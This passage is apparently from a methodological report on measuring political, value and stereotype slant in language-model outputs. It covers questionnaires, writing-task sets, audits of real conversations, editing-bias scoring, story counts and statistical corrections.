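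Some of this inconsistency could be measurement error. Random error lowers a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the correlation between repeated measurements by the same method. If both methods had a reliability of 0.6, they would correlate at only 0.6 even if they measured the same preferences. Nair and Wang checked repeated long answers, which agreed poorly with each other for one model, OLMo. The models they tested were also much weaker than current ones. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a questionnaire score as an estimate of slant in ordinary output. A model's stated opinions can also differ from the direction in which it edits people's drafts, as the next section describes.

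### Standard writing tasks

A set of standard writing tasks is closer to ordinary use. *IssueBench* (2025) takes 3,916 templates for writing requests and 212 political issues from five collections of real conversations between people and language models. It frames each issue in three ways and combines every template with every framing, which produces 2,490,576 prompts. An evaluator can then measure whether a model consistently takes one side of an issue across different kinds of writing.

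Although each request is realistic, the mix is not, because the set of combinations includes every issue equally often. Real users may ask about immigration a hundred times as often as about some other issue on the list. To estimate what people read, the evaluator would have to weight the results by how common each request is. For measuring drift, however, a fixed set of prompts is an advantage, because the evaluator can send the same prompts to every version.

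### Long sessions

Questionnaires and writing tasks usually begin with an empty conversation, but people often ask a question after an hour of talking about something else. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after long tasks. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers on moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts by political thinkers and public figures from the opposing side. The other five models in the reading test changed between 7% and 18% of their answers.

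The debate figure is probably higher than ordinary conversation would produce, because the opponent was trying to persuade and models disagree on many of the questions. The reading figures are more relevant to everyday use. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its political answers after reading, but only 1.7% after doing its own web research. The 1.7% includes any answers that changed by chance, so most of the 13.5% must have come from the reading. These percentages don't measure how much the average slant changed, because answers that move in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

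Lopez-Sola and colleagues had six of their models each hold a 60-message conversation with a copy of itself and then take the Primals Inventory with that conversation still in view. The models' average rose on all four scales and came closer to the human average. The finding that models rate the world as bleaker than people do therefore applies most clearly to the first reply in an empty conversation. Ordinary sessions, such as a user working on a spreadsheet, aren't much like two copies of a model chatting freely, so their effect could be smaller or go the other way. To find out, an evaluator could sample replies from the beginning, middle and end of long sessions and report the slant at each stage separately.

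### Real conversations

The most direct way to learn what users read is to sample it. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies required interpretation rather than just facts. To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values in each one. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide the reply.

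The result was a list of 3,307 values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values appeared in fewer than 0.04%. Many depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, for example, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. To find such links, the researchers compared how often a value and a task occurred together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

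residual = (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − value's share) × (1 − task's share))

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 conversations are about relationships and 300 contain "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about 6 conversations would have both. If 60 do, the residual is (60 − 6) / √(6 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 23, which is too large to be explained by chance. A residual works like a number of standard errors, so it grows with the sample even when the link is no stronger. The strength of the link is the ratio of observed to expected conversations, which is 10 here.

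Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote most of the replies it was labelling. Human reviewers found its labels accurate 98.8% of the time, but a model can label values correctly and still miss one that it treats as a default. The lack of an outside baseline is a more important limit. Without comparable figures for human advisers or another company's model, we can't tell whether 22.9% is a high figure for professionalism. Removing the factual conversations also excludes answers that could be slanted through emphasis, such as one about the effects of tariffs.

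Drift is hard to measure from samples of real conversations because the users change as well as the model. Claude often repeated values that users expressed, such as "authenticity". If more people asked for relationship advice the following month, Claude would mention "healthy boundaries" more often even if the model had not changed. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing the same kinds of request in both months.

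### ChatGPT in users' own accounts

Outside researchers who can't randomly sample a company's conversations can recruit its users instead. Princeton researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project did this between 31 October and 3 November 2026 in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. The 160 participants described their politics in a survey that the researchers never showed to ChatGPT, then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions through the participants' own accounts. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

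Most audits query models through an API, which lets a program send prompts directly to a model. The researchers object that this misses the instructions, search tools and personalisation that companies build into the chatbots people use. ChatGPT's memory, for instance, draws on a user's earlier conversations even if the user never asked it to remember them.

To isolate the effect of memory, the extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, saw all four answers together in random order and scored them from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), without knowing which ones had used memory. The effect of memory is then

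average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

For example, suppose a user's answers score −2 and −1 with memory and 0 and +1 without it. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The two answers within each setting differ by 1, so memory accounts for 1 point of the average gap and ordinary variation for the other.

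Across the real answers, the effect was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and it was largest for questions about the news. The average shift towards the user's party was 0.10 SD, but individual answers could move much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0 without memory. With memory, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

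This design is strong for its purpose because any lean in the judges applies to all four answers and so largely cancels out. The blinding may be imperfect, since an answer that mentions the user's job reveals that memory was on. The evidence that answers move towards the user's party is weaker (p < 0.05) than the evidence that memory makes a difference at all (p < 0.001). Political scientists chose the questions, so the audit doesn't show what these people would normally have read.

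### Is there still one message system?

Personalisation does less to undermine Gerbner's idea of a single message system when the slant shared across users is large. Suppose ChatGPT's election answers lean 0.30 SD to the left without memory, and memory moves them 0.10 SD towards the user's party. Democrats would then read answers that lean 0.40 SD to the left, and Republicans would read answers that lean 0.20 SD to the left. Both groups would still get much the same message, and researchers could reasonably look for a common effect. If there were no shared slant, the same 0.10 SD shift would give the two groups opposite messages.

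An audit should therefore report both the shared slant and the differences between groups of users. For the differences, the number of users matters more than the number of answers, because 10,000 questions sent from one account give a precise result for only one person. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personalisation. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, the model often still has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

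### Six baselines

Whatever the sample, the evaluator needs something to compare it with. The common baselines answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world figures | Do the outputs misrepresent how things are? | No such figures exist for value questions |
| Human texts | Does the model write differently from people? | The result depends on which people |
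| The user's own draft | What did the model change? | It works only for editing |
| An earlier version of the model | Has the slant changed? | Both versions may lean the same way |
| Mirrored prompts | Does the model treat two sides alike? | Equal treatment is not always appropriate |
| Public opinion | Do the model's answers match what people think? | Opinions vary between countries and over time |

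*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) shows why it can help to use two baselines. It compared the gender of characters in model-written stories about 106 occupations with US labour statistics and with an earlier study of which gender people associate with each job. More than 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the occupations, and more than 80% were men in only 5. If, for example, 60% of workers in an occupation are women, most people would guess 75%, and 85% of the model's characters are women, then the stories are 25 points above reality but only 10 points above the stereotype. An evaluator would use the first gap to judge whether readers will get a false picture of the workforce, and the second to judge whether the model exaggerates what people already assume.

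Labour statistics show how many engineers are women, but not how many should be. No census figure can answer value questions like this, because they are about what is good or right rather than how people live. Cultivation researchers had the same problem when they studied trust. They could choose a "television answer" but had no official statistic for the real one. Even deciding that fictional engineers should match the real workforce is a value judgement, since an author might prefer to show a fairer world.

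An evaluator who compares model outputs with human texts has to decide whose writing counts as normal. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* compares models' language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. This shows which party a model sounds more like, but not whether its answers support that party's positions. If one party's members used more technical language about health care, a technical answer would resemble theirs whichever policy it favoured. The report also combines this measure with three others into a single score. Critics of Gerbner's Violence Index objected that it added unlike things together, and the same objection could be made to this score.

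Mirrored prompts, such as matched requests for essays supporting opposing parties, need no outside text for comparison, but using them means assuming that the two sides deserve equal treatment. That assumption is reasonable for two parties' health policies but not for a true claim and a false one. *IssueBench* makes the related point that on some issues we would want a model to take a consistent position. The evaluator should decide which issues those are before seeing the results.

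Public opinion seems the natural substitute for a census of values, but a model could match it in two ways. If 60% of people support a policy, the model could match the spread of opinion by supporting the policy in 60% of its answers, or match the majority by supporting it in all of them. Neither is obviously the right way for a chatbot to behave. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* cautions that OpinionQA, a test that compares models' answers with opinion polls, "is not a benchmark that should be optimized". It is meant to show whose opinions a model reflects. For example, the researchers who built it found that models refined with human feedback tended to reflect the views of more liberal, better educated and richer people.

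The user's own draft and an earlier version of the model are the least controversial baselines, because researchers can use them to see what changed without defining neutrality. Without that definition, though, they can't tell whether the starting point was neutral.

### Asking users what looks slanted

Researchers can also let the public decide what counts as neutral. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. They showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans, asked whether each was slanted and in which direction, and averaged the ratings. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. When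 the team instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant and rated the answers as better.

Hall argues for this standard in *AI's Political Architecture*. Contested value questions have no correct answer against which to measure bias, and AI judges' ratings often differ from the public's. The public is also unlikely to trust companies that grade their own models. Disagreement with a model's answers can't alone explain why people see bias in them. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but in a later round Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models.

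Hall concedes that an accurate answer may look slanted, that an inaccurate one may look neutral, and that a cautious, balanced style may favour the status quo. Hall also concedes that large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly, and doesn't think AI can yet predict people's ratings accurately enough to replace the surveys.

The average rating also depends on who the raters are. If Republicans place an answer 0.6 points to the left of neutral and Democrats place it 0.2 points to the left, a sample with equal numbers of each gives an average of 0.4, and a sample that is 75% Democratic gives 0.3. Raters in another country might put the centre elsewhere. People may also be worse at noticing slant they agree with. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), participants were less accurate at detecting biased wording in statements that matched their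 politics, although the pattern varied with the measure of accuracy.

People's perceptions of a model can change even when the model doesn't. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT was instructed to talk them out of it. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. These participants were more likely to say afterwards that ChatGPT was biased against their side, even though everyone talked to the same model with the same instructions. Hiding the model's name, as Stray and colleagues did in their study of approval, reduces this problem.

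Like per-output classifiers, raters also usually see one answer at a time, so they miss a slant that exists only in how often something happens across many answers.

Perceived slant is a reasonable standard for whether people of different parties would accept a chatbot's answers as fair, but it is less useful for predicting a worldview shift. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, from an average opinion change of 1.20 points to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. ChatGPT argued openly in that experiment, so the result may not apply to a slant in stories or summaries. But if suspicion makes people harder to persuade, the slants that users don't notice could influence them more than the ones they report.

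## How is a slant measured across thousands of outputs?

After choosing a sample and a baseline, an evaluator still has to turn thousands of texts into a number with a margin of error. This is easiest when a model edits people's writing, because each output can be compared with its original draft. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from five families this way, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

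### Scoring a post before and after an edit

In the main test, the models edited Twitter posts from a 2016 research dataset. Each post was labeled as for or against one of six targets: abortion, atheism, feminism, Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and acknowledgement of climate change. The researchers told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning, and worded the request three ways, one of which was "Improve the following post". Each model edited each post five times per wording, or 15 times in all.

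Every post and every edit received a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias of an edit is

bias = score of the edit − score of the original

In one post about feminism, the writer guesses that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud statement that speaking up for equality makes the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of +0.261.

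The scores came from an ensemble of five classifiers. Each one uses a different embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The classifier averages the lists of posts labelled in favour, does the same for posts labelled against, and measures how close a new text is to each average. If a is the text's similarity to the "in favour" average and b its similarity to the "against" average, then

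score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

A text that is equally close to both averages scores 0.5. The constant T determines how quickly the score approaches 0 or 1 as a text gets closer to one side. With T = 0.04, a text that is 0.04 closer to the "in favour" average than to the other scores 0.73. The researchers used 40 labelled posts per topic to set T and weight the classifiers. The ensemble classified 86.6% of posts correctly, with accuracy ranging from 81.6% on feminism to 92.0% on climate change.

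For each topic, the researchers sampled up to 200 posts in favour and 200 against. The balance matters because editing can make posts on either side more forceful. Suppose it moves supporters' posts from 0.80 to 0.90 and opponents' posts from 0.20 to 0.10. In a balanced sample the average bias is zero, correctly showing that neither side has gained. In a sample with three supporters for every opponent, the average bias would be +0.05, and the editor would seem to favour the supporters.

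### Why 6,000 edits are not 6,000 observations

With 400 posts and 15 edits of each, a model produces 6,000 edits per topic. They are not independent, because a sarcastic or badly spelled post may push all 15 of its edits in the same direction. If half of the variation in bias comes from differences between posts, the 6,000 edits carry as much information as

6,000 / (1 + (15 − 1) × 0.5) = 750

independent ones. A standard error that ignored this would be too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and many chance differences would look significant.

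Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average bias while allowing for groups of related measurements:

bias of one edit = average bias + effect of the post's stance + effect of this post + effect of this wording + remaining error

The statistical model uses "random effects" for individual posts and wordings, which means it treats the 400 posts and three wordings as samples from larger populations. The margin of error for the average bias then depends mainly on the number of posts. The same approach would work for stories that share a prompt.

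Three wordings are too few to show how much the result depends on the request. "Make the following post more engaging" might well produce a different lean from "Correct the spelling", which the researchers didn't test.

### Which way the edits leaned

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, had a statistically significant bias on all six targets, towards "in favour" on every one except atheism. The other models had broadly similar biases, although a few were not significant. The results were also similar when the models drafted posts from one-sentence arguments on another set of topics, including a lean towards gun control.

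These estimates leave out edits that ended up on the opposite side from the original post, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view. The researchers separately report these reversals, which are easier to interpret than an average score.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for → against | Gemma 3 12B, against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
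| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Random classifier errors would produce similar numbers of reversals in both directions, so they can't explain rates of 60.8% and 0.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer posts than Gemma, and its few reversals on atheism mostly went in the opposite direction.

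The pattern doesn't match either American party, since Gemma's edits leaned in favour of both Clinton and Trump. It may be that models asked to improve a post make it more cheerful, and a cheerful post is more likely to support a person or a movement and less likely to support executions. Qwen3 32B, for example, turned a sneer at the idea of a woman over 60 as president into a tribute to "resilience, wisdom, and redefining what leadership looks like". Some reversals come from missed sarcasm. A post that mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax became an earnest call for climate action. The effect on readers could be the same whatever the cause, but a company would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

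One weakness of the scores is that they measure how confident the classifiers are about which side a post is on, not how strongly the post takes that side. In one example, a writer jokes nervously that people keep asking about plans to become a vicar. Gemma 3 27B's edit makes the same joke and asks for prayers, and the score falls from 0.231 to 0.061. The edit contains more religious language, but it doesn't seem to make a stronger case against atheism. Subtracting one score from the other does not cancel an error like this, because the error affects only the edit.

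To check the method, Tsirtsis and colleagues added instructions to Gemma 3 12B that described a range of ideological viewpoints. Its bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. This shows that the scores respond to real changes in slant, but not that a score difference of zero means a neutral edit. Human ratings of a few hundred pairs of posts and edits would help to test that. The researchers also fed the measured biases into a model of how opinions spread through a network, so any error in the measurements affects that model's results.

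They then tested whether a model's edits lean towards the opinions it states. Each model wrote a statement about each topic beginning with "I believe that", and the ensemble scored it. Across pairs of model and topic, stated opinion and editing bias correlated at r = 0.41. Five models and six topics give only 30 pairs, so even if the pairs were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.67. They are not independent, because the models resemble each other. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable but their edits shifted posts the other way, so an evaluator who relied only on the statements would have got the direction of the slant wrong.

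### X's "Explain this post"

The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, adds context to another user's post. X has published the instructions it gives Grok, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature outside the site. They took 39 posts that supported abortion rights (pro-choice) and 39 that opposed abortion (pro-life), each from a different account. Grok explained each post five times, in three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims (78 × 5 × 3).

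Many of the claims were neutral, so the classifiers from the editing test were no use here. The researchers had GPT-5.4 label each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral, using 15 labelled examples as a guide. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it.

The researchers summarised the difference in two numbers:

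support bias = share of pro-life claims on pro-life posts − share of pro-choice claims on pro-choice posts

opposition bias = share of pro-life claims on pro-choice posts − share of pro-choice claims on pro-life posts

Support bias and opposition bias would both be zero if Grok treated the two sides alike. A mixed-effects model, which accounted for correlations between claims about the same post or from the same answer, estimated the support bias at 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38) and the opposition bias at 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08). Grok therefore favoured the pro-life side mainly by agreeing with pro-life posts more often, and only slightly by contradicting pro-choice posts more often.

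These figures could reflect the content of the posts rather than a slant in Grok. If the pro-life posts happened to mention more events or studies that Grok could confirm, Grok would support them more often even without a slant. To address this, the researchers reran the audit, removing each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn. Only one guideline made a significant difference to both biases. That guideline is an instruction to provide truthful insights, "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and including it raised the support bias by 0.20 and the opposition bias by 0.05. The posts were the same with and without the guideline, so their content can't explain the change.

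Without that guideline, neither bias was statistically significant, though 78 posts can't rule out a small lean. The posts also date from 2016 and concern one topic. Still, this is unusually good evidence about the cause of a slant. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and a reviewer who read it could not have predicted which side it would help.

### Existing policies and new ones

An evaluator can also hold a question fixed and change only which option is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo did this with dilemmas about climate policy. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy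 and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. Each had two versions, one for a new policy and one for an existing policy, which gave 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 answers from six chatbots. An AI model sorted the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots favoured the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so all six seem to share the lean toward existing policies. Two newer models also showed it.

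The study also reports that the odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the overall percentages imply a ratio of

(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.34 / 0.66) = 4.5

The higher figure probably comes from comparing answers within the same scenario, which usually gives a larger odds ratio than pooling all the answers. The gap of 36 percentage points is easier to interpret than either ratio.

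As with the edited posts, the evidence is weaker than the number of answers suggests. Twenty-eight thousand answers to 24 scenarios give a precise measure of how the chatbots respond to those scenarios, but a much less precise one of how they would respond to others. The researchers also found no strong sign of the lean in recipes or advice about home heating.

Part of the gap may be reasonable, since repealing a policy has drawbacks of its own and people may have made plans around it. Humans also tend to prefer what already exists, and we would need their answers to the same dilemmas to tell whether chatbots do so more. But this lean would be hard to detect with a test for political bias, because it favours whichever party's policy is already in force.

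### Counting characters in half a million stories

Stories have no draft to compare them with, so researchers audit them by looking for patterns in who does what across a large sample, much as Gerbner's team did in message system analysis.

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They wrote 100 prompts about school, work and relationships and sent each one to each model 1,000 times. None of the prompts mentioned race or gender. Half described characters of equal standing, and the other half put one character in a stronger position, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

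The researchers trained a model on 150 hand-labelled examples to find the characters' names and pronouns. On a test set of 4,600 stories, about 98% of the names it picked out were correct, and it missed fewer than 1%. The researchers then estimated race from first names using Florida voter records, in which people report their own race. They split each name between groups, so a character called John counts as 0.88 of a white person because 88% of people with that name are white. Most of the stories never state a character's race, so the estimate reflects what a name suggests to readers.

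When the characters had equal standing, between 71% and 84% of them were white by this measure, depending on the model and the setting, compared with 59% of the US population. For the unequal pairs, the researchers calculated a subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = group's share of the weaker roles / group's share of the stronger roles

In the school stories, the name Maria belonged to 13,580 struggling students and 364 star students, a ratio of 37. For John the ratio was 0.57. If names had nothing to do with roles, every ratio would be close to 1, so 1 serves as the baseline. Gerbner's team reported a similar kind of ratio for television, which showed six older women as victims for every one who hurt somebody.

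Ratios become unstable when one of the counts is small. Juan was a struggling student 2,213 times and a star student 12 times, a ratio of 184. Another 12 stories with Juan as the star would halve it. Some of the paper's most striking figures, such as a ratio above 1,300 for Latino boys in Claude 2's school stories, also depend on a small count. Differences in shares are more stable. Across the 75,000 school stories with unequal pairs that the five models wrote, Maria was the struggling student in about 18% and the star in about 0.5%.

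These figures describe models that are now three years old. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) analysed about 150,000 children's stories from newer OpenAI and DeepSeek models and found that the stories matched psychologists' findings on gender stereotypes more closely as the models got larger. There is therefore no reason to assume that better models will remove such patterns by themselves.

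Close reading can find patterns that a count of names can't, as it did in the 11,800 stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected by nationality. One of the two researchers did most of the reading, which covered the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories and samples from many other countries. In the Norwegian stories, a young woman typically meets a spirit in the forest and restores her village's balance with nature. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Norway's best-known folk tales have almost the opposite plot, in which a boy leaves home, wins half a kingdom and never looks back.

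| | Gerbner's team | Rettberg and Wigers | Shieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,674 programmes | 11,800 stories | 500,000 stories |
| Coding | 12 to 16 trained coders | Mostly one reader, plus word counts | A trained model for names, two researchers for stereotypes |
| Check on the coding | Two pairs coded each programme | Informal readings by colleagues | Hand-labelled test set for names, agreement between raters for stereotypes |
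| Baseline | Crime statistics | Folk tales and films, informally | Population figures |

The main weakness of the nationality study is that it had no second coder. Two people could independently code a random sample of 200 stories for a few features, such as whether the hero returns to a small town and whether a community event solves the problem. Their coefficient of agreement would show whether other readers see the same plot. If 80% of the sampled stories had a feature, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points. As a partial human comparison, Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* count of 424 films from Hallmark, an American television channel, in which 40% had a heroine who returns to the small town where she grew up. The plot was therefore common in one kind of human storytelling before chatbots existed.

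All 11,800 stories also come from one prompt, "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story", with only the nationality changed. When the researchers left out the word "potential", most of the stories were in the country's language instead of English. Other small changes to the prompt might change the plots.

This problem affects comparisons between nationalities less because the rest of the prompt stays the same. The Israeli army appears as an opponent in some of the Palestinian stories, while the opponents in the Israeli stories are vague, such as masked individuals or a property developer. An evaluator could count how often each kind of opponent appears.

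### Finding a slant nobody listed

An evaluator who decides in advance to count names will find only patterns in names. Rettberg and Wigers found their patterns by reading, which is slow and depends on what the reader notices. *Marked Personas* (2023) automated part of this work by having models describe people from various groups, then using a statistical test to pick out the words that distinguished each group from a default such as white men. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts.

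A word list can't reveal a difference in plot or attitude. To find those, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, trained GPT-3 to read samples from two collections of text and propose a difference in plain English. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a statement of what the user wants to know, and called the task D5. The models in both papers are long out of date, but the procedure is still a good template:

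1. Split each collection in half at random, and put one half of each aside.
2. Show a model samples from the other halves, along with the goal, and collect 60 proposed differences.
3. Have a second model check every proposal against many individual texts.
4. Discard proposals that don't pass a significance test.
5. Have people check the survivors on the texts set aside at the start.

The strength of a proposed difference is the share of texts in collection A that fit the description minus the share in collection B. In the invented example of the 10,000 stories, the strength of "the hero stays in their home town" would be 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

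The goal matters because the most obvious difference is rarely the interesting one. Without a goal, a model comparing AI stories with human stories might report that the AI stories have fewer spelling mistakes. In tests with known answers, D5 was correct 12% more often when it had the goal. For a worldview audit, the goal could be to find differences in what gets rewarded in the stories, or in who gets blamed.

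Testing on the other half of the texts is necessary because a chance difference can pass a test on the same texts that suggested it. If ten stories in the first half happen to feature a greedy mayor, the model may propose greedy mayors as a difference, and those ten stories will then count as evidence for it. In the second half, greedy mayors will be no more common than usual.

Testing many proposed differences also produces false discoveries by chance. D5 proposes 120 differences per comparison, 60 in each direction, and keeps those with p < 0.001. Even if the tests were sound and the two collections did not differ, it would keep a false difference in about one comparison in eight. Across the 675 comparisons that Zhong and colleagues assembled, that would add up to around 80 false discoveries.

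The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 120 tests and a 5% level, a proposal needs p < 0.05/120 = 0.0004. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/120. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0009, 0.0015 and 0.004, and the rest are much larger. The limits for those five are 0.0004, 0.0008, 0.0013, 0.0017 and 0.0021, so four proposals pass, compared with two under Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for an open-ended search, because missing a real slant is a serious error and a follow-up study can rule out the occasional false one.

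Small slants may never be tested, because open-ended discovery can miss them. If a model reads ten stories from each collection, about six of the AI stories and five of the human ones should have a hero who stays. Chance will make these counts equal or reverse them about 40% of the time. With 200 stories from each, this happens only about 2% of the time. Current models can read that many at once, but they may still miss the difference. Open-ended discovery therefore works best for large differences, and the evaluator should add a list of value questions to test directly.

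More recent work applies the idea to model output. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) looks for unlisted associations in short stories about characters with a given identity in a given place. It also prompts for balanced or negative versions, which is useful because a model that writes cheerful stories by default may reveal what it associates with a group only when something has to go wrong in the story.

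In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) also started without a list. They collected 20,000 stories by giving four models simple requests such as "Tell me a story." A fifth model extracted the names, places and professions, and 663 words remained after filtering. A statistical method that looks for a sudden drop in frequency then separated 11 words from the rest. At least one of the 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

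Writing about lighthouses is not a slant, because lighthouses are not a question of values. But the professions in the stories include clockmaker, baker and fisherman, and Hamilton and Mimno describe the settings as idyllic and pre-modern. Rettberg and Wigers had already found nostalgia in stories from a different model with a different prompt. Because these findings agree, it is worth testing whether models' stories favour the past over the present.

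### Average and spread

A model can have no slant and still narrow the range of views people read. Suppose half of the human essays on a policy score 0.2 and half score 0.8, while every essay from a model scores 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the slant is zero, but anyone who reads only the model's essays will never read one that firmly supports or opposes the policy.

When a model reduces the spread of scores, unusual views decline the most. If scores follow a bell curve and a model halves their standard deviation without changing the average, the number of texts more than two original standard deviations from the average falls from about 455 in 10,000 to fewer than one.

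For scores on a scale, the simplest measure of spread is the standard deviation, and 10,000 outputs are enough to estimate it to within about 1%. For categories, such as plots or metaphors, evaluators can use the probability that two randomly chosen outputs match, which is the sum of the squares of each category's share. Dividing 1 by this probability gives the effective number of categories. When 80.5% of models' metaphors for time were rivers, two random answers were both rivers 0.805² = 65% of the time, so the effective number of metaphors was at most about 1.5, even if all the other answers were different from each other.

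Classifier error affects the spread differently from the average. Random errors cancel in an average, but they add to the variation in the scores and can hide a narrowing. Suppose human texts have a true SD of 0.2, model texts have 0.1, and the judge's random errors have an SD of 0.2. The measured SDs will be

√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 and √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22

The true spread has fallen by half, but the measured spread has fallen by only about a fifth. The evaluator can estimate the judge's random error by having it score the same texts several times, and subtract the variance of that error from the measured variance. The evaluator will still need human labels to account for errors that the judge repeats every time.

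A change in spread also affects how large a slant looks when it is measured in standard deviations (SD). A shift of 0.05 points is 0.25 SD if the SD is 0.2, but 0.5 SD if it is 0.1. An evaluator who divides by the model's own SD could report that a slant has doubled when only the spread has fallen. It is safer to report the shift in the original units and to use the SD of the human texts for any effect size.

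Hamilton and Mimno's study includes a human baseline, which claims about narrowing often lack. The name Elias appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, about 900 times the rate of 2.7 per million in 2,700 contemporary books. Novels are not an ideal comparison for 640-word stories, but amateur stories from Reddit gave similar results. The prompts were as vague as possible, and users who describe the story they want may get more variety. Hamilton and Mimno found similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but did not study those in detail.

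Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used to train it as an assistant contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the examples the model learned to imitate and 10.9% in the final stage, which rewards good answers. Hamilton and Mimno suspect the slant arises because models learn to avoid the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories and draw on what is left, but they have not tested this. Either way, an evaluator could not have predicted how often lighthouses appear in the output from how often they appear in the training data.

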